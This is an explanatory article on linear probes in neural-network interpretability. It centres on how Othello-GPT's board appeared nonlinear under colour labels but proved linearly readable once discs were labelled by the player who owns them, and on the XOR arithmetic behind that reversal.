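# When a Failed Linear Probe Was Aimed at the Wrong Variable

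## What does a linear probe test, and what does its failure say?

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal state. A researcher records the numbers the network computes between input and output, then trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. The property might be a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. If the probe predicts well, the numbers carried the property in some form, but poor predictions are harder to interpret. At least one well-known conclusion drawn from such a failure was overturned when other researchers probed for a slightly different property. That conclusion was about Othello-GPT, a network that learned from move sequences of the board game Othello.

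### Activations and training

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, from the previous layer's vector. The vector at a given layer and position in the input is called an *activation*. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each token has its own activation at every layer.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, starts with a stored vector for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as taking its input from the stream with one matrix multiplication and adding its result back with another, leaving aside a normalization step.

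These networks learn by next-token prediction. Given a sequence, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody supplies labels for grammar, truth or the position of pieces on a board. If the activations contain information about these, it is there because it helped with prediction, or by accident.

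### Linear and nonlinear probes

A *linear probe* computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation and W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Many probes also add a constant to each sum, giving softmax(Wx + b). Alain and Bengio introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

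A *nonlinear probe* has a hidden layer between its input and output. The version in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) is softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This lets the probe combine features in ways that weighted sums alone cannot.

Either kind of probe needs a *target variable*, the quantity it learns to predict. The researcher sets the target by labelling the data, and so has to decide beforehand which property to look for. Belinkov (2021) lists this as one of the method's limitations in *Probing Classifiers*.

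A two-dimensional example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, which record two yes-or-no facts about the input, A and B, as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The four possible activations are the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear probe with two possible answers divides the plane with a straight line, with one answer on each side. If the target is A, the vertical line through the middle separates the two answers, and the weights are (1, 0). A is *linearly readable*, and so is B.

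A linear probe cannot compute XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of A and B holds. The probe would need a positive score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b at (1, −1) and at (−1, 1). The weights cancel when those two scores are added, leaving 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores at the other two corners must be negative and also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative too, which is impossible. A line can get at most three corners right. The usual training procedure does worse when given equal numbers of all four corners, because it settles on zero weights and predicts fifty-fifty everywhere. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute XOR. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and their sum is 2 when the facts differ and 0 when they agree.

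The network was the same for both targets. A researcher who had tried only XOR would have correctly reported that linear probes fail on this network, even though each of the network's two coordinates has a plain meaning.

### Why linear readability matters

Linear probes are of interest partly because each network layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in a single step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such features "linearly accessible" and argue that nonlinear encodings are usually inefficient because later layers need extra steps to unpack them. The final step of a language model has the same form as a linear probe, with a weighted sum for each token followed by a softmax. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability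 of token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the last activation and γ(y) is a stored vector for the token.

The other attraction is that researchers can edit a feature once they have located it. If the feature corresponds to a direction v, they can perform an *intervention*, replacing the activation x with x + αv during a run, where α sets the size of the change, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They have to choose v carefully, because the weights that read a feature need not point in the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose a network writes feature a along (1, 0) and feature b along (1, 1), so that the activation is (a + b, b). The weights that recover a are (1, −1), but adding (1, −1) to the activation raises a by 2 and lowers b by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises only a. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*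 (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, because under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av while a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw.

Both lines of work rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. In the 2022 formulation, each feature has a direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature can be a very complicated function of the input, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also separates linear from one-dimensional, allowing for features that take up several dimensions but still add and scale as vectors do. The 2022 paper notes that whether a representation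 is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", a point that probing researchers could have taken more seriously.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks encode all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they encode some features linearly. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models place on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that the variable in question is not one of those encoded linearly.

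### The form of a negative result

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of data. They define a variable as linearly represented there if some weights W and constants b keep the probe's average loss (its error, on whatever measure the researcher has chosen) within a stated tolerance. A failed probe therefore means only that the average loss exceeds the tolerance for every choice of W and b, so no weights in this probe class recovered this variable from this layer on these data.

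When a linear probe fails, it is fairly safe to conclude that no weights would have worked. Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Too little data can still make the result unreliable. A nonlinear probe may also fail because it trained badly.

A probe's result depends on the layer and token position it is trained on. Alain and Bengio trained probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. With the same labels throughout, the error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. Token position matters because a language model that processes a sentence from left to right cannot encode at the third word a fact that is not determined until the tenth.

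Changing the probe class can also turn a failure into a success. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats linear probes as the simplest in a series of polynomial probes. Second-degree probes, the next in the series, can multiply two weighted sums together. One multiplication is enough for the square above, where the product x₁x₂ is negative exactly when the facts differ. On a task about agreement between tokens, the simplest second-degree probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, a score for ranking two classes on which 50 points is chance and 100 is perfect. Changing the data can also change the result. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test by vector arithmetic and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

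The last of these is the variable, which is the easiest to overlook because a target such as "the state of the board" or "whether the sentence is true" hardly looks like a choice. The reversals examined below all come from changing the variable.

### Absent, nonlinear or unused

A failed probe can suggest several conclusions that are easy to confuse. One, that the information is *absent*, is almost never literally right. Belinkov collects examples of it from early probing papers, including the 2018 statement by Hupkes and colleagues that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the variable T. Processing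 can lose information but never add any. If different inputs always produce different activations, no information is lost, and the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but it is hard to avoid its conclusion that the activations still contain anything the input determines.

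Information can be harder to extract from one representation than from another. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this by measuring information relative to a permitted class of predictors. Under this definition, computation can make information usable, as decrypting a message does. Calling information "absent" after a linear probe fails is therefore defensible only if it means "not available to a linear predictor", which just restates the result.

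A more careful conclusion is that the information is present but not linear. The usual evidence is a nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails. Critics reply that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and researchers have devised control tasks and other checks to detect this. Pimentel and colleagues reject this worry and argue that the best-performing probe is always the right one for measuring information. But even if the nonlinear probe is sound, the finding concerns only the target variable. In the square, XOR is present but not linearly readable, even though the network's encoding is linear. Going from "this variable is not linearly readable" to "the network encodes this state nonlinearly" assumes that the variable describes the state in the same terms as the network's encoding does, and the failed probe did not test that assumption.

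Finally, information can be *present but unused*, which is mainly a reason for caution when a probe succeeds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered linguistic properties about equally well whether or not a network had been trained on a task that required them. A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two coordinates through random layers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the layers were about 100 units wide.

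A linear probe's failure also doesn't show whether the network uses the variable. A later layer could compute XOR from the square with two hidden units, as the nonlinear probe did, and base the output on the result. Testing whether a network uses a variable requires interventions, whether the probe succeeds or fails.

When a linear probe fails on a state that a network evidently tracks, is the encoding nonlinear, or did the researcher use the wrong variable to describe the state? If a linear probe then succeeds on another variable, how much of that success is due to the network, and how much to the new labels?

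## How was Othello-GPT's board found to be linear?

Othello-GPT came out of a dispute about what a network can learn from next-token prediction. Some researchers held that it could learn only "surface statistics", meaning long lists of correlations between tokens. Others suspected that it could form an internal model of whatever process produces the sequences. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a paragraph, but a short program can compute the exact state of a board game. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained a network on Othello and looked for the board in its activations.

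Kenneth Li, the lead author, explained the probes with a story in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many games it starts calling out its own moves, which are almost always legal. The players can't tell how until one of them finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The probes were meant to find a similar representation of the board inside Othello-GPT.

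### The game and the network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

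A filled square never becomes empty again, so the list of moves so far shows directly which squares are empty. Colour is much harder to work out, because a disc can flip several times, sometimes after a move at the far end of the board. A programmer would normally update the board after every move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop, so it has to compute the board at every point in the game in parallel, within those few layers.

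Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its activations are vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play begins. A game is a string of these tokens, such as E3, D3, C4. Nothing in a token marks which player made the move or which squares are neighbours, and the token vectors start out random.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, so training did not reward good strategy. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time. They had only about 140,000 championship games, and a version trained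 on those predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

### Probing for colour

At each layer, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty after the latest move (the *colour labels*). A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, because on average slightly more than half the squares are filled over a whole game.

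The linear probes did only slightly better than that. Their lowest error was 20.4%, after the third layer, and it rose to 23.1% by the eighth. On a randomly initialized network, the same kind of probe had an error of 26.7% to 28.9%. Training on 20 million games therefore reduced the linear probes' error by only about five to seven percentage points.

Even the 20.4% error rate makes the linear probes look better than they were, because it includes empty squares, which are easy to classify. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy as early as the middle of the first layer. If nearly all of the 20.4% came from confusing black with white, the probe gave the wrong colour for about 38% of the filled squares, compared with 50% for random guessing.

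The nonlinear probe had an error of 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. It probably did not compute the board from traces of the moves, because the random network also preserves such traces, and there the nonlinear probe's error stayed between 25.4% and 26.4%, barely better than the linear probe's. Chance variation doesn't explain the difference either, since Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points. The contrast was smaller in the version trained on championship games, where the lowest error was 23.6% for linear probes and 9.4% for nonlinear ones.

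The team concluded from the linear results that if the network represented the board at all, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". By the end of the paper, they made the stronger claim that it appears "nonlinear in an essential way". Both conclusions rest on the assumption that "the board state" means black, white and empty, which was reasonable for a game with black and white discs. The team had another reason to believe in a nonlinear encoding, which was that when they edited activations using the nonlinear probe, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

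Readers took the result the same way. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum summary from January 2023, inferred that what the network had learned "isn't simply a matter of having an 'E3 neuron'".

### Neuron 1393

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was suspicious of the probe results because he thought that if researchers really understood how a network encoded a board, they should be able to read and edit it with simple tools. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) gives two possible explanations for the results. Either the network encoded the board nonlinearly and could compute with that encoding directly, or it encoded some simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe was combining them into colours. Nanda favoured the second explanation, but he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against it.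 He then spent about 20 hours on the question.

Nanda began with activation patching, rather than training more probes, to find the parts of the network that mattered to a single prediction. He took the first 30 moves of one game and made a second version that differed only in the last move, which he changed from H0 to G0. (His square names count from zero.) This made C0, previously a legal next move, illegal. He then ran the network on the second version and overwrote selected activations with their values from the first, to see which would restore C0's score. One neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, recovered 75% of the difference in that score by itself. A neuron here is a unit that produces one number from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

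To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and examined the boards at the 1% of moves where the neuron was most active. Two squares mattered, D1 and E2. On some of these boards D1 was black and E2 white, and on others the colors were reversed. The neuron also tended to fire on every other move within a game, odd-numbered moves in some games and even-numbered in others.

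He then swapped black and white on alternate moves and averaged the boards again. This time, D1 always held a disc belonging to the opponent of the player about to move, and E2 always held one of that player's own. The squares C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, the player can place a disc there and trap D1. The neuron was responding to a position that makes C0 a legal move, and its output raised C0's score.

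This description of neuron 1393 is too simple. Nearly all its strong activations came on boards with the diagonal pattern, but it also had negative activations on many boards with the same pattern, which Nanda did not explain. He did find a few other neurons that made sense only after the colours were swapped. He had also missed an earlier clue. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information between positions, drew only on every second move. Nanda and colleagues later showed that some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

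The neuron gave Nanda a possible explanation for the earlier probes' failure. He wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based."

### Two probes pointing opposite ways

Nanda first tested this idea by splitting the data by whose turn it was. He kept the labels black, white and empty because relabelling every other board looked like a nuisance to code. He trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves, with Black to play, and another on even-numbered moves, with White to play. Within each half, the player about to move is always the same colour, so labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them by owner. Using four million games and the activations after layer 6, both probes came close to perfect accuracy.

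Comparing the two probes revealed more than their accuracy did. For each square, Nanda subtracted the weights for white from the weights for black, which gives a direction v along which the probe separates the two colours. The direction from the odd-move probe turned out to be nearly the negative of the direction from the even-move probe:

v(even) ≈ −v(odd)

Suppose an activation x has a large positive component along v(odd). This indicates a black disc on that square when Black is about to play and a white disc when White is. Either way, the disc belongs to the player about to move, so a single direction encodes ownership throughout the game. A linear colour probe trained on all moves together would have to reverse its direction every turn, which it can't do.

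The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves once Nanda swapped black and white in its answers, although it made more mistakes in the corners. It had never been trained on those positions. If the two probes had just found separate ways to fit their own halves of the data, the odd-move probe would not be expected to work on even moves.

The test was somewhat easier than the original one. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of every game, where the network's activations behaved oddly. He had also excluded games in which a player passed. After a pass, the players swap odd and even moves. He first thought of the new variable as "next player" versus "previous player". Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested describing it as "my" colour versus "their" colour.

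### Accuracy layer by layer

Nanda then did a more systematic study with Andrew Lee, who ran the experiments, and Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written the original Othello paper. They used the network that the first team had trained and released, so a difference in training cannot explain the results. This time they did change the labels. On odd-numbered moves, black discs became MINE and white discs YOURS, and on even-numbered moves the reverse. EMPTY stayed the same. In these *ownership labels*, "mine" refers to the player about to move, since the network predicts moves for both sides.

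They trained a separate linear probe for each layer on up to 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 training samples turned out to be enough, and tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The accuracies they published are percentages of squares classified correctly:

| Activation | Colour, linear probe | Colour, nonlinear probe | Ownership, linear probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
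| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

At their best layers, the linear colour probe misclassifies 16 of the 64 squares on an average board, the nonlinear colour probe a little under one, and the linear ownership probe about a quarter of a square. The linear ownership probe makes about a third as many errors as the nonlinear colour probe, even though it is the simpler kind of probe. The linear colour probe hardly improves after x¹, while the other two keep improving until x⁶. The linear colour results alone might have led someone to conclude that the middle layers did no further processing of the board.

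The ownership score of 90.9% in the top row looks too high. In the paper's notation, x⁰ is the residual stream before any layer has added to it, so it should contain little beyond the latest move. The two colour scores fit this, since they are close to the 61.8% obtained by always guessing the most common colour for each square at each turn. But Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere that at this point their probe can tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time, and a probe cannot pick the right one of three answers more often than it gets that simpler distinction right. The most likely explanation is that the ownership scores come from one layer later than their labels indicate. If so, each should be compared with the colour scores one row down. The linear ownership probe still beats the nonlinear colour probe in every such comparison, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

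The random-network baseline in the same study is less helpful because its accuracy was 34% to 37%, worse than answering "empty" every time. The original study's random network is a stricter baseline, since linear colour probes on it were right on 71% to 73% of squares. On the trained network, the best linear colour probe was 79.6% accurate in the original study and 75.0% in the later one, both far below 99.6%.

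The ownership probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network fails to compute the whole board at that stage or no longer needs to, since most of the remaining empty squares are then legal moves. They also found that the network linearly encodes which discs had just flipped, which involves neither set of names. A linear probe for these flips scored 97.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms.

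### What the result overturned

Nanda learned afterwards that Olah and Wattenberg had already disagreed about the original probe results. By his second-hand account, Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a truly nonlinear one. Olah was right, but the disagreement between two experienced researchers suggests that the ownership labels were less obvious beforehand than they look in hindsight. Nanda counts the outcome as moderate evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which seems fair for a single small network trained on a board game.

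The claim about the form of the encoding was wrong, because a board that 64 linear readouts can recover almost perfectly is not "nonlinear in an essential way". The original measurements still hold. Linear probes fail on colour, as the second team found when they tried them, and nonlinear probes succeed.

The larger claim, that a network trained only on lists of moves comes to encode the board, also survived, and is now stronger because a linear probe can compute much less of the board itself. Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" those of the first team. That is true of the data and the main thesis, but less true of the first team's word "essential".

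One objection to the larger claim applies equally to both sets of labels. *Large language models learn to represent the world* points out that in most positions a list of the legal moves reveals much about the board. A probe could therefore partly reconstruct the board from any network that can predict legal moves, whether or not the network uses a board to find them. Only interventions can answer this objection, and both teams carried them out.

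Nanda and colleagues describe the colour labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Wattenberg, whose own expectation had been wrong, contributed an analogy. Suppose a network that models the physical world computes the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. Researchers looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but it is linear for the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

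## Why does labelling discs by owner succeed where colour fails?

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on whose turn it is. Colour is the XOR of these two facts, so if a network encodes them linearly and separately, no linear probe can read colour from it. The published accuracies fit this account well, but it also assumes that the network does not make the XOR itself linearly readable, as some networks do.

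### Colour as a product

Take a single filled square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. With colour c written as +1 for black and −1 for white,

c = m × t

Suppose the network records m on one axis and t on another. A linear probe for colour computes a score s = w₁m + w₂t + b and classifies a disc as black if s is positive, so it is right whenever c × s is positive.

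| Owner | To move | (m, t) | Colour | c × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | (1, 1) | Black | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| Mine | White | (1, −1) | White | −w₁ + w₂ − b |
| Yours | Black | (−1, 1) | White | w₁ − w₂ − b |
| Yours | White | (−1, −1) | Black | −w₁ − w₂ + b |

If the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with both m and t. Half of the discs labelled "mine" are black, and half of the discs on the board are black when Black is about to move.

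This is the XOR problem again. A line can get three of the four cases right, but the trained probe gives fifty-fifty odds in every case, because the last column adds up to zero whatever the weights are. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is log(1 + e^(−cs)) for each case, so a wrong score raises the loss more than an equally large right score lowers it. The average loss is therefore lowest, at log 2 or about 0.69, when every score is zero.

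With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1, for example, the last column becomes 1, 1, 1 and −3, so the probe fails only when White is to move and the disc is Black's. Its accuracy is 75%, but its average loss is about 1.00, because the one confident mistake adds more loss than the three less confident correct answers remove. Training moves away from this solution, so part of the colour probe's failure comes from the loss function.

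The axes don't have to be at right angles, because the score is a weighted sum of m and t either way. When the turn is fixed, c is either m or −m, so a linear probe can recover it. This is why Nanda's odd-move and even-move probes point in opposite directions.

The algebra does not favour ownership over colour. Since t × t = 1, m = c × t also holds. An ownership probe would fail in the same way on a network that encoded colour and turn on separate axes. The different results for the two labels are therefore evidence about Othello-GPT, not just about which label is simpler.

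The two hidden units that compute XOR also give the product:

c = 1 − ReLU(m − t) − ReLU(t − m)

Nanda conjectured that the original nonlinear probe found a disc's colour by reading its owner and the turn, then taking their XOR. In a later replication, *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained new probes on the released network using 1,000 random games. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy on colour from 74.5% to 89.2%, but made almost no difference on ownership (98.5% with it, 98.6% without). These results are consistent with the hidden layer combining owner and turn, although Garg did not examine the hidden units.

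### Checking the published accuracies

If this account is right, a linear colour probe should detect which squares are filled but identify their colour little better than chance. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, which is therefore the share of squares that are filled. A probe that detected every filled square but picked its colour at random would be right 47.05 + 52.95/2 = 73.5% of the time.

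The best linear colour probes were 79.6% accurate in the original study and 75.0% in the one by Nanda and colleagues. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and reached 75.8%. If these probes made no mistakes about which squares were filled, they were right about the colour of 61%, 53% and 54% of the filled squares respectively. These percentages are calculated from the published scores, not measured in the studies. The results for the randomly initialized network in the original study are even closer to the coin-flip calculation, which gives an error of 26.5%, as the lowest error of its linear probes was 26.7%.

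A footnote in the original paper gives 47% as the error for always answering "empty", which contradicts the figure in the main text. The game starts with four discs and every move adds one, so there are n + 4 discs after n moves. Over the first 59 moves of a full game, the average is 34 discs, or 53% of the board, so always answering "empty" is wrong 53% of the time. The footnote probably gives the accuracy instead of the error. If only 47% of squares were filled, the coin-flip calculation would give 76.5%, and all the later colour probes would have done worse than guessing.

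The replication by Hazineh and colleagues also helps explain the oddly high ownership score at x⁰ in the earlier table. Its ownership accuracies after layers 1 to 4 were 90.8%, 94.8%, 97.1% and 98.3%, almost identical to those Nanda and colleagues list for x⁰ to x³. This supports the suspicion that the layer labels in that table are one too low.

The colour probes do better than chance partly because the four cases in the table are not quite equally common. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one more, which shifts the balance by at least three discs towards the player who made it. Because the players alternate, the one who has just moved leads by at least 1.5 discs on average (ignoring passes). With 34 discs on the board, guessing that every disc belongs to that player is right at least 52% of the time. A linear probe can make this guess from t alone, which would account for most of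 the advantage over chance in the two later studies.

Something more is needed to explain the 61% in the original study, and knowing who placed each disc would be enough. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. The linear classifiers predicted colour with 76% accuracy and the nonlinear ones with 80%. The original linear probe, at 79.6%, did no better than the nonlinear classifiers.

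Garg then gave a linear probe both this summary and the network's activations. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for colour (76.8% without them, 76.7% with them), but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% for ownership. A linear colour probe therefore gives no evidence that the network computes flips, even though the ownership probe recovers nearly all of them from the same network.

### When colour would also have been linear

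The argument so far assumes that the network stores only m and t. Suppose it also stores their product on a third axis. The four cases (m, t, mt) are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads colour directly. A linear probe on m and t alone can read 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two facts, all except XOR and its opposite, and adding the third axis lets it read all 16. The colour probe's failure therefore also implies that Othello-GPT does not store colour strongly along its own direction.

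This is less obvious than it may seem, because language models often make XORs readable. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether they do so for almost any pair of features, useful or not. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested something close to this, and Marks expected his experiments to refute it.

Marks took true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B's activations, taken from the fourteenth layer at the full stop, almost perfectly classified the XOR of two features, meaning whether exactly one of them was present. The features were starting with "Alice" and containing "not". The same was true of other pairs, including whether a text ended with "true" or "false" and then with "banana" or "shed", although a language model has no obvious use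 for the XOR of those two.

When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but probes for their XOR no longer scored above 75%, the accuracy from getting three of the four cases right. Readable XORs therefore seem to depend on something the model learned. Not every XOR is readable, though. Another researcher ran a similar test on a different model, combining the "Alice" prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and provisionally reported an accuracy of at most 75%.

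A readable XOR can make a probe unreliable, depending on how strongly the network stores it. Suppose a network stores a fact a at full strength and its XOR with another fact b, written as the product ab, at strength k. If a probe for a is trained only on data where b is +1, a and ab are identical, so the probe uses both, and its score is proportional to a + k²ab = a(1 + k²b). On new data with b = −1, this becomes a(1 − k²). If the XOR is as strong as the fact itself, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If k is one half, the score shrinks but keeps the right sign. In Marks's data the XOR was weaker than either fact: "not" showed up on the strongest direction of variation and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

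We can use the same reasoning to check whether Othello-GPT also stores colour. If it stored colour k times as strongly as ownership, a colour probe trained on odd moves would learn the direction (1, k) in the plane of ownership and colour, and one trained on even moves would learn (−1, k). These directions are perpendicular if k = 1 and exactly opposite if k = 0. Nanda found them nearly opposite, so any stored colour signal must be weak.

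One explanation researchers have proposed is that language models make XORs readable as a side effect of other computation. If a network consistently encodes one fact slightly differently when another is present, a probe can use the difference to read the XOR. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which the network computes many features that correlate weakly with combinations of the two facts, and the probe adds them up. Fabien Roger tested the side-effect idea by passing artificial data through ten random layers. XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each fact, but not when it contained only one.

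Alternatively, the XORs may be useful. Shah pointed out that combining other features with "not" may be what a model needs to handle negation. Early layers also cannot determine which combinations later layers will need, so computing many of them in advance could help.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a worked example of the side-effect explanation. Newgas trained a small network with one hidden layer, usually of 1,000 ReLU units, on 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time. Its task was to compute AND for all 4,950 pairs of inputs. Training spread every computation across all the units rather than giving each pair its own small group. Each unit gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25.

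For any two inputs, the units fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. Leaving out the other inputs and adding a constant of 0.05, a unit in each group outputs:

| Inputs on | Group ++ | Group +− | Group −+ | Group −− |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

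Adding the ++ and −− columns, subtracting the +− and −+ columns, and multiplying by 4 gives AND. Adding the +− and −+ columns, subtracting the −− column twice, and multiplying by 20/3 gives XOR, which the network was never trained to compute. Because the four columns are linearly independent, every yes-or-no function of the two inputs is a weighted sum of them.

On the four groups, reading XOR takes larger weights (20/3 and 40/3) than reading a single input (4 and 8/3). Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal should favour the single input. Newgas suggests this is one reason probes often generalize even when XORs are readable, though some penalties can reverse the preference.

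Newgas got a similar result, with somewhat more error, from a first layer frozen at random weights. This seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled model, in which XORs were not readable. Still, the toy model suggests why colour might stay unreadable in Othello-GPT. Its method relies on few inputs being on at once, because each additional active input adds noise, and with ten or more on, training began to produce cruder solutions. An Othello board has 34 filled squares on average. This explanation is a guess, since nobody designed the toy model with Othello in mind.

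### Why a network might encode ownership

Othello's rules are the same for both players, so if every disc changes colour and the turn switches, the legal moves stay the same. Hazineh and colleagues argue that ownership is therefore the natural encoding for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because finding a legal move requires only knowing which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent.

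The diagonal pattern that Nanda found with neuron 1393 (C0 empty, D1 the opponent's, E2 the player's own) shows how much this saves. Let e be +1 if C0 is empty and −1 if not, and let m be zero on an empty square. Then one unit can detect the pattern:

ReLU(e − m(D1) + m(E2) − 2)

This is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With colours, the network would need one unit for Black's turn and another for White's:

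ReLU(e − c(D1) + c(E2) + t − 3)

ReLU(e + c(D1) − c(E2) − t − 3)

If discs are encoded by colour, no single unit can detect this pattern on both players' turns, for the same reason that no line separates XOR. Encoding ownership halves the number of units needed for this pattern and for every other line along which a player can trap discs.

Labelling discs by owner also complicates copying information from earlier moves, which attention heads do, because every disc's label changes sign each turn unless the disc has just flipped. A label copied from two moves ago has the right sign, but one copied from the previous move has to be reversed. A head applies the same matrix to everything it copies, so it can't keep the sign for some moves and reverse it for others.

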